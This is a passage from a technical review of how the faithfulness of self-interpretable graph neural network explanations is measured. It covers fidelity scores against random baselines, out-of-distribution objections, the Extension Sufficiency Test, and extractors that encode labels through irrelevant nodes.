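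| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+P | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+T | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |

The clearest success is PIGNN+P on BBBP. Keeping only the highlighted part changed 7% of the labels, compared with 20% for random parts. Removing the highlighted part changed 33%, compared with 22% for random parts. Both gaps are more than three times their standard errors, so the highlighted atoms influence the prediction more than other atoms do.

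On BBBP, ProtGNN's explanations preserve the prediction better than random subgraphs do, with an Unf of 0.15 against 0.27. But removing them changed 21% of the predicted labels, about the same as the 20% changed by removing random subgraphs. This may be because several parts of a molecule carry the same information, which would make the highlighted part sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

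The worst result is for PIGNN+P on Ba2Motif. Its explanation subgraphs were less sufficient than random ones, and removing them changed only 1% of the labels, against 50% for random removal. PIGNN+P had therefore highlighted a part of the graph that barely affected its predictions. PIGNN+T differs only in its similarity function and prototype losses, but its Unf on the same dataset was 0.03. Accuracy did not reveal this difference, as it was 100% for PIGNN+P and 98% for PIGNN+T.

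No model was consistently faithful across the datasets, and Christiansen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to claim such models are faithful by design. They suspect that the prototype models fall short because the translation from prototypes to subgraphs is inexact.

Their results suggest that the models are better at producing sufficient explanations than necessary ones, but their text says the opposite. It cites Unf and Fid⁻ looking better than Fid⁺, but Unf and Fid⁻ measure sufficiency. The comparison with random subgraphs also supports this reading. The models' own subgraphs beat random ones on Fid⁻ in 11 of the table's 14 rows, by 10 percentage points on average over all 14, but on Fid⁺ in only seven, with no average advantage.

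They also write that GISST's Unf on BAMultiShapes was 45% worse than random, but in the table it is slightly better than random, at 0.11 against 0.13. The statement does fit GISST's scores on BBBP, 0.22 against 0.15, though these varied so much between runs that the gap is only about one standard error.

### When random subgraphs score just as well

On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations have an Unf of 0.00, the score for perfect faithfulness, but so do random subgraphs. This means the model's probabilities barely changed whichever part of the molecule was kept. The score therefore can't show that the highlighted atoms are more relevant than any others.

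ProtGNN's probabilities on MUTAG moved so little, and its Unf was so low, probably because many of its predictions were close to even to begin with. Keeping only a random subgraph changed 18% of its labels. For Unf still to round to 0.00, the predictions that changed label can have moved no further than from about 56% to 44% on average.

On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations score better than random ones on both Fid⁻ and Fid⁺. Keeping only the highlighted part (Fid⁻) changed 10% of the labels, compared with 18% for random explanations, and removing it (Fid⁺) changed 34%, compared with 20%. Each run had only about 20 test graphs, so these gaps amount to between one and three molecules and are weak evidence for the explanations.

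PIGNN+P's scores on BAMultiShapes are tied in a different way. Fid⁻ and Fid⁺ are both 0.54 for its own subgraphs and for random ones, and all four scores have a standard deviation of 0.00 over the five runs. This would happen if the model gave every incomplete graph the same label, because whether the label changed would then depend only on the original prediction. In that case, the choice of subgraph could not affect the scores, so they provide no evidence for or against the explanations.

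The random baseline may also be too easy to beat. Christiansen and colleagues say only that the random subgraphs are the same size as the explanations. If those subgraphs consist of scattered nodes, a connected explanation could beat them just because it is connected, since message passing needs edges. Random connected subgraphs would be a harder and fairer comparison.

Post-hoc explainers have the same trouble with random baselines. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, tested explainers on nine real datasets and found that choosing edges at random was about as faithful as the best-known methods, and sometimes more so. Their measure of unfaithfulness is older than the one based on KL divergence:

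$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{u'\in\mathcal K}\big\lVert f(G_{u'})-f(t(E_u,G_{u'}))\big\rVert_2$$

The set $\mathcal K$ contains node *u* and slightly altered copies of it. For each node *u'* in this set, $G_{u'}$ is the part of the graph that affects its prediction, and *t* removes whatever the explanation $E_u$ marks as unimportant. The explanation stays the same for every copy, so it has to work for similar inputs as well as the original. The distance between the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.42.

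The results for ProtGNN and PIGNN come from an extended abstract that Christiansen and colleagues call preliminary. It covers only graph classification and includes no model that classifies by a vote among nearest neighbours, so it doesn't test SE-GNN.

### Subgraphs unlike the training data

The most common objection to these tests is that an isolated subgraph is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, where a nitro group has only two edges. A network trained on complete molecules has never received two edges by themselves, so if its prediction changes, the cause could be the missing atoms or the unfamiliar input.

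This could happen because of the architectures described earlier. If ProtGNN's encoder adds up the node embeddings, cutting a molecule down to a fragment changes its distances to all the prototypes, even if the fragment contains every atom that matters.

PIGNN compares prototypes with single nodes, so graph size matters less. But nodes at the edge of a cut-out region lose some of their neighbours, which changes their embeddings. One of these altered nodes might match a prototype of the wrong class better than any node in the original graph did.

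In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) plotted a trained GIN's embeddings of MUTAG molecules and explanation subgraphs. The explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules. The network classified these fragments as non-toxic, although they were valid parts of toxic molecules.

They then scored several ways of choosing edges by how well the chosen edges preserved the predicted probability. Random edges scored highest on Ba2Motif. On MNISTbin, which contains handwritten digits converted to graphs, the highest score went to a method that reversed the correct answer, marking the irrelevant edges as important. The correct edges themselves scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset with known answers except Benzene. Amara and colleagues point out that the scores can't show whether unfamiliar inputs misled the network or whether it relied on edges other than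 the ones people consider correct.

This objection weakens some, but not all, of the results for self-interpretable models. Comparing explanations with random subgraphs partly corrects for it, because both are incomplete graphs of the same size. The correction fails when a model gives every fragment the same label, as PIGNN+P seems to do on BAMultiShapes.

PIGNN+P's failure on Ba2Motif is harder to blame on unfamiliar inputs. With the highlighted part removed, the model still gave 99% of the graphs their original label, and those labels covered both classes. Unfamiliar inputs might explain why a prediction changes, but they can't easily explain how the model still distinguished houses from cycles. The rest of the graph must still have contained information the model used.

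### Removing less, or retraining

A simple way to keep the test graphs familiar is to remove fewer edges. Zheng and colleagues define partial versions of both fidelity scores:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb E\big[p(G)-p(G-\mathcal E_{\alpha_1})\big],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb E\big[p(G)-p(\mathcal E+\mathcal C_{\alpha_2})\big]$$

Here *p* is the probability of the label, $\mathcal E_{\alpha_1}$ is a random sample that includes each of the explanation's edges with probability α₁, and $\mathcal C_{\alpha_2}$ is a random sample that includes each of the other edges with probability α₂. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the full removal again.

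The experiments set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9. For a graph with 28 edges and a ten-edge explanation, the necessity test removes one explanation edge on average instead of ten. The sufficiency test removes about two of the other 18 edges instead of all of them. Averaging over 50 samples makes up for the smaller change in each sample.

To test whether the new scores rank explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues progressively corrupted the planted motifs by deleting correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good necessity score should fall as errors increase, giving a rank correlation near −1 between the two. For a GCN, the original Fid⁺ had correlations of 0.23, 0.10, −0.92 and −0.19 on four datasets, so it was reliable on only one. The partial version had correlations between −0.99 and −1 on all four. For a GIN, the partial version reached −1 on three datasets but +1 on the fourth, Tree-Grid,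 where it ranked the worst explanations highest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalised poorly there because it was designed to classify whole graphs.

This validation depends on the network using the planted motif. If the network relied on something else, a faithful explanation would look wrong. Like the original scores, the partial scores ignore the explanation's size, so highlighting the entire graph still gets the best possible score.

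Amara and colleagues change the network instead of the size of the removal. They delete the edges that an explainer ranks highest, first 10%, then 20% and so on, and fine-tune the network on the reduced training graphs at each level. Their GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy on the reduced test graphs. If removing the top 10% of edges lowers accuracy from 95% to 60%, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.40, which shows that those edges carried information the network couldn't replace. Most of the explainers they tested were no better than random on this measure, although GNNExplainer was among the better ones.

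Fine-tuning changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises houses only by the triangle under the roof. If the tester deletes the roofs, the fine-tuned network could learn to recognise the remaining square, and accuracy would stay high. The roof edges would then appear unimportant, although the original network depended on them completely. Amara and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the importance of correlated edges can stay hidden until all of them are removed.

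Retraining on explanations can also leak the answer. If an explainer removes rings from one class and chains from the other, the network can learn the class from what is missing. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning the network only once, with parts of the input removed at random and no reference to any explanation. They then limit the removal during the test to the largest share β that the network met in fine-tuning. For an input with *n* elements and an explanation of size *s*, the share of the explanation removed is

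$$\alpha^+=\min\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

If a graph has 100 elements and the explanation contains 40 of them, a test meant to remove half the explanation would normally remove 20 elements. If β is 0.1, it removes only 10.

Zheng and colleagues tested this method on images, time series and text, but not on graphs. It ranked deliberately damaged explanations more accurately than earlier metrics did. Fine-tuning would also be awkward for a self-interpretable model such as ProtGNN, because it changes the encoder that produces both the explanation and the prediction. The test would then score a slightly different model from the one whose prototypes the reader has seen.

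A more recent metric tests whether an explanation identifies the real cause of the label. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train new networks to focus on the nodes an explainer marks as relevant, then measure how much this improves accuracy on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in molecular weight. The metric is useful to a chemist looking for causes, but it doesn't test faithfulness, because an accurate explanation of a network that classified molecules by size should score badly.

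The newer metrics haven't replaced the original scores. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) still measures fidelity by masking, though it acknowledges the problem of comparing a real molecule with a masked one. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) ranks explainers by Fid⁺ minus Fid⁻, averaged over explanations of different sizes.

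### Later scores for prototype models

Liu and colleagues tested ProtGNN and PGIB by masking similarity scores inside the model, which avoids incomplete graphs. Their version of Fid⁺ is the average drop in the correct class's probability after masking the most class-specific prototypes, and their Fid⁻ is the average drop after keeping only those prototypes. For GraphOracle, they mask stored subgraphs instead. The table gives Fid⁺ and then Fid⁻, in percentage points, with half of the prototypes or subgraphs selected.

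| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 3.9 / 3.4 | −0.3 / 21.5 | 32.8 / 0.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.0 / 0.1 | 4.1 / 14.3 | 20.9 / 0.0 |
| BACE | 12.8 / 8.5 | 5.5 / 1.6 | 26.2 / 0.0 |
| Ba2Motif | 7.7 / 12.3 | −0.2 / 1.1 | 26.6 / 0.1 |
| BA-LRP | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.1 / 44.0 | 29.3 / −0.4 |
| HIN | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 31.5 | 27.1 / 0.4 |

(The published Fid⁺ row for GraphOracle on BA-LRP repeats the one for HIN, so the 29.3 here comes from adding its Fid⁻ to the reported difference between the two scores.)

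PGIB shows the same pattern on MUTAG and BA-LRP as on HIN, where part of the prediction seemed to bypass the prototypes. Masking the selected half barely changed the probability, but keeping only that half lowered it by 21.5 points on MUTAG and 44.0 points on BA-LRP.

ProtGNN's scores are harder to interpret. On Mutagenicity, BA-LRP and HIN, either half of the prototypes gives almost the same probability as the full set. This could be because the prototypes duplicate each other or because the predictions are very confident. For example, if each half gave the correct class a lead of 8 over the other class, for a total lead of 16, the probability would stay above 99.9% with either half masked, even though every prototype contributed to the class scores.

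Masking a random half of the prototypes would show whether ProtGNN's weights identify the important ones, but Liu and colleagues don't include this baseline. They also designed GraphOracle, the model that does best. Because they mask scores instead of atoms and bonds, their test measures the prototypes' role in the last layer, and a model could do well on it while highlighting the wrong part of every molecule.

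Deleting the highlighted edges and checking whether the prediction changes would be a poor test of SE-GNN's explanations. Deleting the highlighted citations around a Cora paper doesn't remove the paper's own words, which still affect the node similarity, and that makes up half of the total similarity. The predicted topic could therefore stay the same even if the highlighted citations accounted for all of the structure similarity. Measuring the change in structure similarity, and comparing it with the change after deleting the same number of random citations, would test the explanation more directly.

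Some rules are difficult to explain with any subgraph. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) tested two models that select a subgraph, SMGNN and GSAT, on datasets including TopoFeature, where labels depend on a motif and on whether a quantity reaches a threshold. Adding a linear classifier alongside each network made the explanations considerably more faithful, apparently because the linear part could handle the threshold and leave the motif to the network. On GOODMotif, where the linear part had no advantage, faithfulness didn't change significantly. A prototype model that had learned to count nitro groups would have the same problem, because highlighting one group can't show how many the model required.

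## Unfaithful explanations that the usual scores miss

An explanation can pass a faithfulness test and still misrepresent the model, because each test makes only certain changes to the graph. Research on this problem has mostly studied subgraph extractors, such as GISST, SMGNN and GSAT, in which one network (the extractor) selects part of the graph and a second (the classifier) predicts from it. Nearest-neighbour and most prototype models work differently, so the results below don't apply to them directly.

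### Scores that disagree

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can score well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another. One reason is that metrics differ in which changes to the graph they allow. In the earlier example, a network classifies molecules by their number of atoms but highlights a nitro group. Deleting bonds outside the group leaves the number of atoms the same, so a metric that deletes only bonds would give the group a perfect score for sufficiency. Deleting the other atoms would change the prediction and show that the explanation is unfaithful.

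*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* uses a definition from the same research group that works with any set of changes:

$$\mathrm{Suf}=e^{-a},\qquad \mathrm{Nec}=1-e^{-b},\qquad \mathrm{Faith}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Suf}\cdot\mathrm{Nec}}{\mathrm{Suf}+\mathrm{Nec}}$$

Here *a* is the share of random changes outside the explanation that alter the predicted label, and *b* is the share of random changes inside it that do. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 70%, sufficiency is 0.82, necessity is 0.50 and overall faithfulness is 0.62. The paper's text gives necessity a maximum of 1, but the formula gives only 0.63 when every change inside the explanation alters the label. A perfect explanation therefore has an overall faithfulness of only 0.77.

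Azzolin, Longa and colleagues also prove that perfectly faithful explanations can be useless for ordinary GNNs that are injective, meaning that they give different graphs different embeddings. Every atom then affects the embedding, so presumably only the whole molecule can account for the output exactly, and highlighting all of it is uninformative. The result doesn't apply to subgraph extractors, whose classifiers can ignore whatever the extractor leaves out. ProtGNN encodes the whole graph, so it would probably have the same problem if its encoder were injective.

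Faithfulness also affects how well a model performs on unfamiliar data. Even if an extractor finds the part of the graph that determines the label in every setting, the model can fail in a new setting when other parts influence its predictions.

### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

Extractors are usually trained with a penalty that favours small explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* analyses the effect of this penalty on GISST, GSAT and two relatives of GSAT, LRI and GMT. It assumes that the model always predicts correctly and scores every edge as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Under these assumptions, the training objective is lowest when the explanation is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label on its own, which the paper calls a trivial explanation.

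Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" if a graph contains at least one edge, and its input is a triangle. The trivial explanation is any one of the three edges. That edge is sufficient, but the prediction is still "yes" after deleting it because two other edges remain, so its necessity and overall faithfulness are zero. Only an explanation with all three edges would score above zero.

One edge is a complete reason for answering "yes", just as either group was in the molecule with two nitro groups, so a score of zero seems harsh. A more serious problem is that a reader can't tell which rule the model follows from its trivial explanations. Suppose a second classifier answers "yes" only if every node has an edge. Its trivial explanation for the triangle is also a single edge, and the two classifiers have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree. If a graph has two connected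 nodes and one isolated node, the second classifier answers "no" because of the isolated node. But any single node on its own also gets "no", so the explanation may highlight one of the connected nodes instead.

A stricter standard, the prime implicant explanation, distinguishes the two classifiers. Such an explanation keeps the label the same whatever other parts of the graph are added back, and no smaller part of it does. For the first classifier, one edge of the triangle is enough. For the second, adding back the third node without its edges changes the label to "no", so the explanation needs two edges.

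When a label depends only on whether a motif is present, trivial explanations of positive cases also meet the stricter standard. Looking for the smallest subgraph is therefore reasonable for tasks such as detecting house motifs, but it can mislead when the rule depends on the whole graph.

### Signalling the label through irrelevant nodes

Extractors can also highlight something irrelevant to the label. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with RBGV, a synthetic dataset of graphs with randomly connected red and blue nodes. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red, and to class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both isolated.

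A model can classify every graph correctly with these two rules:

- **Extractor:** highlight the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise.
- **Classifier:** predict class 1 if the highlighted node is violet, and class 0 if it is green.

For a graph with 15 blue and 12 red nodes, the extractor highlights the violet node and the classifier correctly predicts class 1. A reader would conclude that the violet node mattered, although every graph has one. The extractor actually determined the class by counting the red and blue nodes, then passed the violet node to the classifier as a code for class 1.

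Theorem 1 of the paper shows that common training objectives permit this. It assumes that the graph fully determines its label, that every graph contains a set of nodes with one for each class, and that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing. GSAT, LRI, CAL, SMGNN and GMT-lin (a version of GMT) can then achieve the lowest possible expected loss while using these nodes as a code.

The size penalty can even favour the code. SMGNN's penalty is proportional to the share of nodes it highlights. In the 29-node example graph, the penalty for highlighting all 27 red and blue nodes is 27 times the penalty for highlighting only the violet node, although both choices allow perfect classification. CAL has no size penalty, and its loss can be the same for both choices.

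An extension of the theorem allows the code to use whole subgraphs, which don't have to appear in every graph. Both results show only that such solutions exist, and training may find a better solution. Azzolin and colleagues also show that a developer can deliberately make a model give such explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

### How the code passes the usual tests

The necessity score Fid⁺ can't detect the code, because the classifier depends on it. If a tester deletes the highlighted node, the classifier has no information to use and its prediction becomes uncertain, so Fid⁺ rates the node as necessary.

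The sufficiency score Fid⁻ detects these unfaithful explanations only some of the time. When the model runs on the green node alone, there are no red or blue nodes. This counts as a tie, so the model still predicts class 0, and the green node passes both tests. The violet node fails Fid⁻ because the tie changes the prediction from class 1 to class 0. A sufficiency test that deletes only edges misses both explanations, because it never changes the number of red and blue nodes.

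Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation *R* and tries adding back different parts of the graph *G*:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here *f* is the complete model, including its extractor, and *d* measures how much the prediction changes. Because the test takes the maximum, one large change is enough to count against the explanation. Most graphs have too many versions *G′* to try them all, so the test samples them at random. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for each remaining edge.

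With unlimited samples, EST would accept one edge of the triangle as an explanation for the classifier that only needs an edge, although that explanation has an overall faithfulness of zero. It would reject the same edge for the classifier that needs every node to have an edge, because some versions include the third node without its edges.

With a limited number of samples, EST can miss the code. For the graph with 15 blue and 12 red nodes, each random version has a 35% chance of changing the prediction, so 50 versions will almost certainly expose the violet node. With 60 blue and 20 red nodes, the chance is about four in a million per version, so the explanation would almost always pass even though it is just as misleading.

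### A benchmark of known failures

To compare the metrics, Azzolin and colleagues collected explanations that they knew to be unfaithful from versions of SMGNN, GSAT and DIR, an extractor that keeps a fixed share of the nodes. They then calculated each metric's rejection ratio. For a sufficiency metric, this is the share of explanations for which at least one permitted change alters the prediction:

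$$\mathrm{RejRatio}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\ \max_{G'}\ \mathbb 1\{f(G)\neq f(G')\}$$

*D* is the set of graphs with their explanations, and *G′* ranges over up to 50 altered versions of each graph. An altered version also counts against the explanation if the model is very uncertain about it, for example if the model gives a probability between 40% and 60% in a two-class problem. A necessity metric reverses the condition and rejects an explanation if some change to the highlighted part leaves the prediction the same. Since every explanation is unfaithful, the ideal ratio is 100%.

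MNISTsp contains handwritten digits converted to graphs of image patches. SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment, and every graph includes an isolated comma and full stop. MUTAG here means the larger dataset of that name. The table gives the range over the three models, in per cent. Partial Fid⁻ deletes random edges outside the explanation, and the swap test replaces everything outside it with the corresponding part of another graph from the same class.

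| Dataset | Fid⁻ | Fid⁺ | Partial Fid⁻ | Swap test | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

On MUTAG, Fid⁺ accepted at least 95% of the misleading explanations, while EST rejected nearly all of them. But on RBGV and SST2P, EST rejected only about 50–60% of them, so passing EST is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

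EST also has more chances to reject an explanation, because Fid⁻ and Fid⁺ each make only one change per graph. With more samples, EST's ratio for GSAT on RBGV rose to about 65%, while the other metrics improved little.

A metric could get a high ratio by rejecting every explanation, as a second experiment shows. Azzolin and colleagues trained models whose explanations included all the relevant information on RBGV and MNISTsp. EST wrongly rejected 1% to 7% of these explanations, while the swap test rejected 35% to 93%, so the swap test's 99% on MUTAG is hard to trust. Azzolin and colleagues did not check EST this way on MUTAG, where removing random atoms may create molecules so unfamiliar that the prediction changes even if the explanation is faithful. They accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one.

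Explanations that look right can be just as misleading. In another experiment, the models' explanations highlighted the digit in an image, but their predictions also depended on coloured patches that indicated the class. Giving the patches another class's colour cut accuracy from almost 100% to below 4%. EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's, while partial Fid⁻ rejected 0% and 16%.

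### Did such explanations arise in ordinary training?

They did for some models. Azzolin and colleagues trained the three extractors without steering them towards any particular explanation. The table leaves out two DIR models that failed to learn their task, and its last column describes examples from single training runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typically highlighted |
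|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | the violet node for class 0, one blue node for class 1 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | the green and violet nodes for class 0, nothing for class 1 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | single atoms, such as carbon or nitrogen |
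| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | single atoms, such as carbon or hydrogen |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | words that express emotion |

The clearest failures came from models whose settings pushed them unusually hard to highlight very little. On MNISTsp, SMGNN's size penalty was 100 times as large as in the baseline version. DIR could highlight only 1% of the nodes on RBGV, down from 50%, and 10% on SST2P, down from 60%. GSAT kept its baseline settings. In the RBGV run shown, it used red and blue nodes instead of the irrelevant colours, but its explanation still didn't show that the model had to count all the red and blue nodes.

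The results on MUTAG are harder to interpret because the correct explanation is unknown. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the highlighted atoms alone reveal little about the label, but a model might use them together with their surroundings.

GSAT passed EST on SST2P only because highlighting the whole sentence leaves nothing to change. EST can detect missing information but not unnecessary additions.

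### Applying the model to its own explanation

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied unnecessary additions to explanations in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. They found that subgraph extractors trained with different random seeds gave different explanations, which they attribute to weak pressure to keep explanations small. Too little pressure can therefore fill an explanation with irrelevant edges, while too much can encourage explanations that act as a code.

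A year later, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, linked faithfulness to self-consistency. The idea is to give the model its own explanation as a new input and see whether it produces the same explanation again. If the explanation contains everything the model relied on, it should stay the same. One measure is the average change in the edge scores:

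$$\mathrm{ESC}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\big|m^{(1)}_{ij}-m^{(2)}_{ij}\big|$$

*E* is the set of edges, and $m^{(1)}_{ij}$ and $m^{(2)}_{ij}$ are an edge's scores in the first and second rounds. If four edges score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 in the first round and 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in the second, the average change is 0.1. Tai and colleagues found that most changes affected unimportant features. Additional training for self-consistency improved the explanations on several measures.

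Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, give a direct cause for the changes. An extractor computes edge scores from node embeddings. In the second round, low-scoring edges carry weaker messages, which changes the embeddings and can change the scores.

This doesn't explain why some scores remain stable. Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a lasting signal that they are important or unimportant, while other edges' scores depend mainly on their surroundings. They tested this with SMGNN on Ba2Motif, where they treated the planted motif's edges as important. With a weak size penalty, the motif's scores stayed largely stable. With a strong penalty, the scores became more sensitive to changes in nearby edges, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%.

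The experiment supports the idea that surroundings affect scores, but it doesn't show that there are separate kinds of edge. Neighbouring edges share a node, so their scores might change together for other reasons.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct explanations. They multiply each edge's original score by $1-\eta\Delta$, where Δ is the change in that score between rounds and η sets the strength of the correction, and replace negative results with zero. With η at 1, an edge whose score drops from 0.7 to 0.3 ends at 0.42, below a stable edge at 0.6. The second round adds only about 4% to 6% to the computation. But if the model keeps its original prediction, the reader sees scores that the classifier didn't use. Predicting again from the corrected scores may change the prediction.

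Self-consistency doesn't rule out a code either. When the RBGV model receives only the green node, red and blue are tied again, so it highlights the same node. The explanation is perfectly self-consistent even though it is unrelated to how the model decided.

### What this implies for prototypes and neighbours

Azzolin and colleagues treat prototype models as alternative designs outside their focus, so we have to infer from how prototype models work whether the findings apply to them.

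PGIB is the closest match because it selects a subgraph before comparing it with prototypes. That design doesn't prevent the extractor from signalling the label through its choice of subgraph. This could happen on the older MUTAG set, where every molecule has both a nitro group and a ring. An extractor could base its decision on some other property, then highlight the nitro group in mutagenic molecules and the ring in harmless ones. The explanations would look chemically sensible but wouldn't show the property that determined the decision.

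ProtGNN+ also selects subgraphs, one for each prototype, but its training does less to encourage a code. The network that weights its edges is trained to match the prototypes of every class, so it isn't directly rewarded for revealing the label. A version of EST would still be useful. A tester could keep the part highlighted for one prototype, delete random atoms elsewhere and measure how much the similarity to that prototype changes.

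Prototypes may make some codes easier to notice. If a model signalled one class with a carbon atom and the other with a hydrogen atom, its prototypes would probably show those atoms, and a chemist would be suspicious. A code that used nitro groups and rings would attract less attention.

Signalling would be a different problem from the inexact translation that Christiansen and colleagues suspect in prototype models. Even if the drawn subgraph exactly matched what the prototype layer received, it might not show why the extractor chose it.

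A nearest-neighbour model such as SE-GNN has no extractor, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to its vote. But its encoder could do something similar by working out a paper's topic and giving the paper almost the same embedding as every labelled paper on that topic. The reader could then learn the predicted class from the neighbours, but nothing more from which papers were listed. SE-GNN's label loss encourages such embeddings, while its contrastive losses discourage them.

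A user could check for this by comparing the target's similarity scores with all the labelled papers in the predicted class. If all 20 scores were between 0.97 and 0.98, while papers on other topics scored below 0.2, the vote would be exact but the choice of neighbours would be almost arbitrary.
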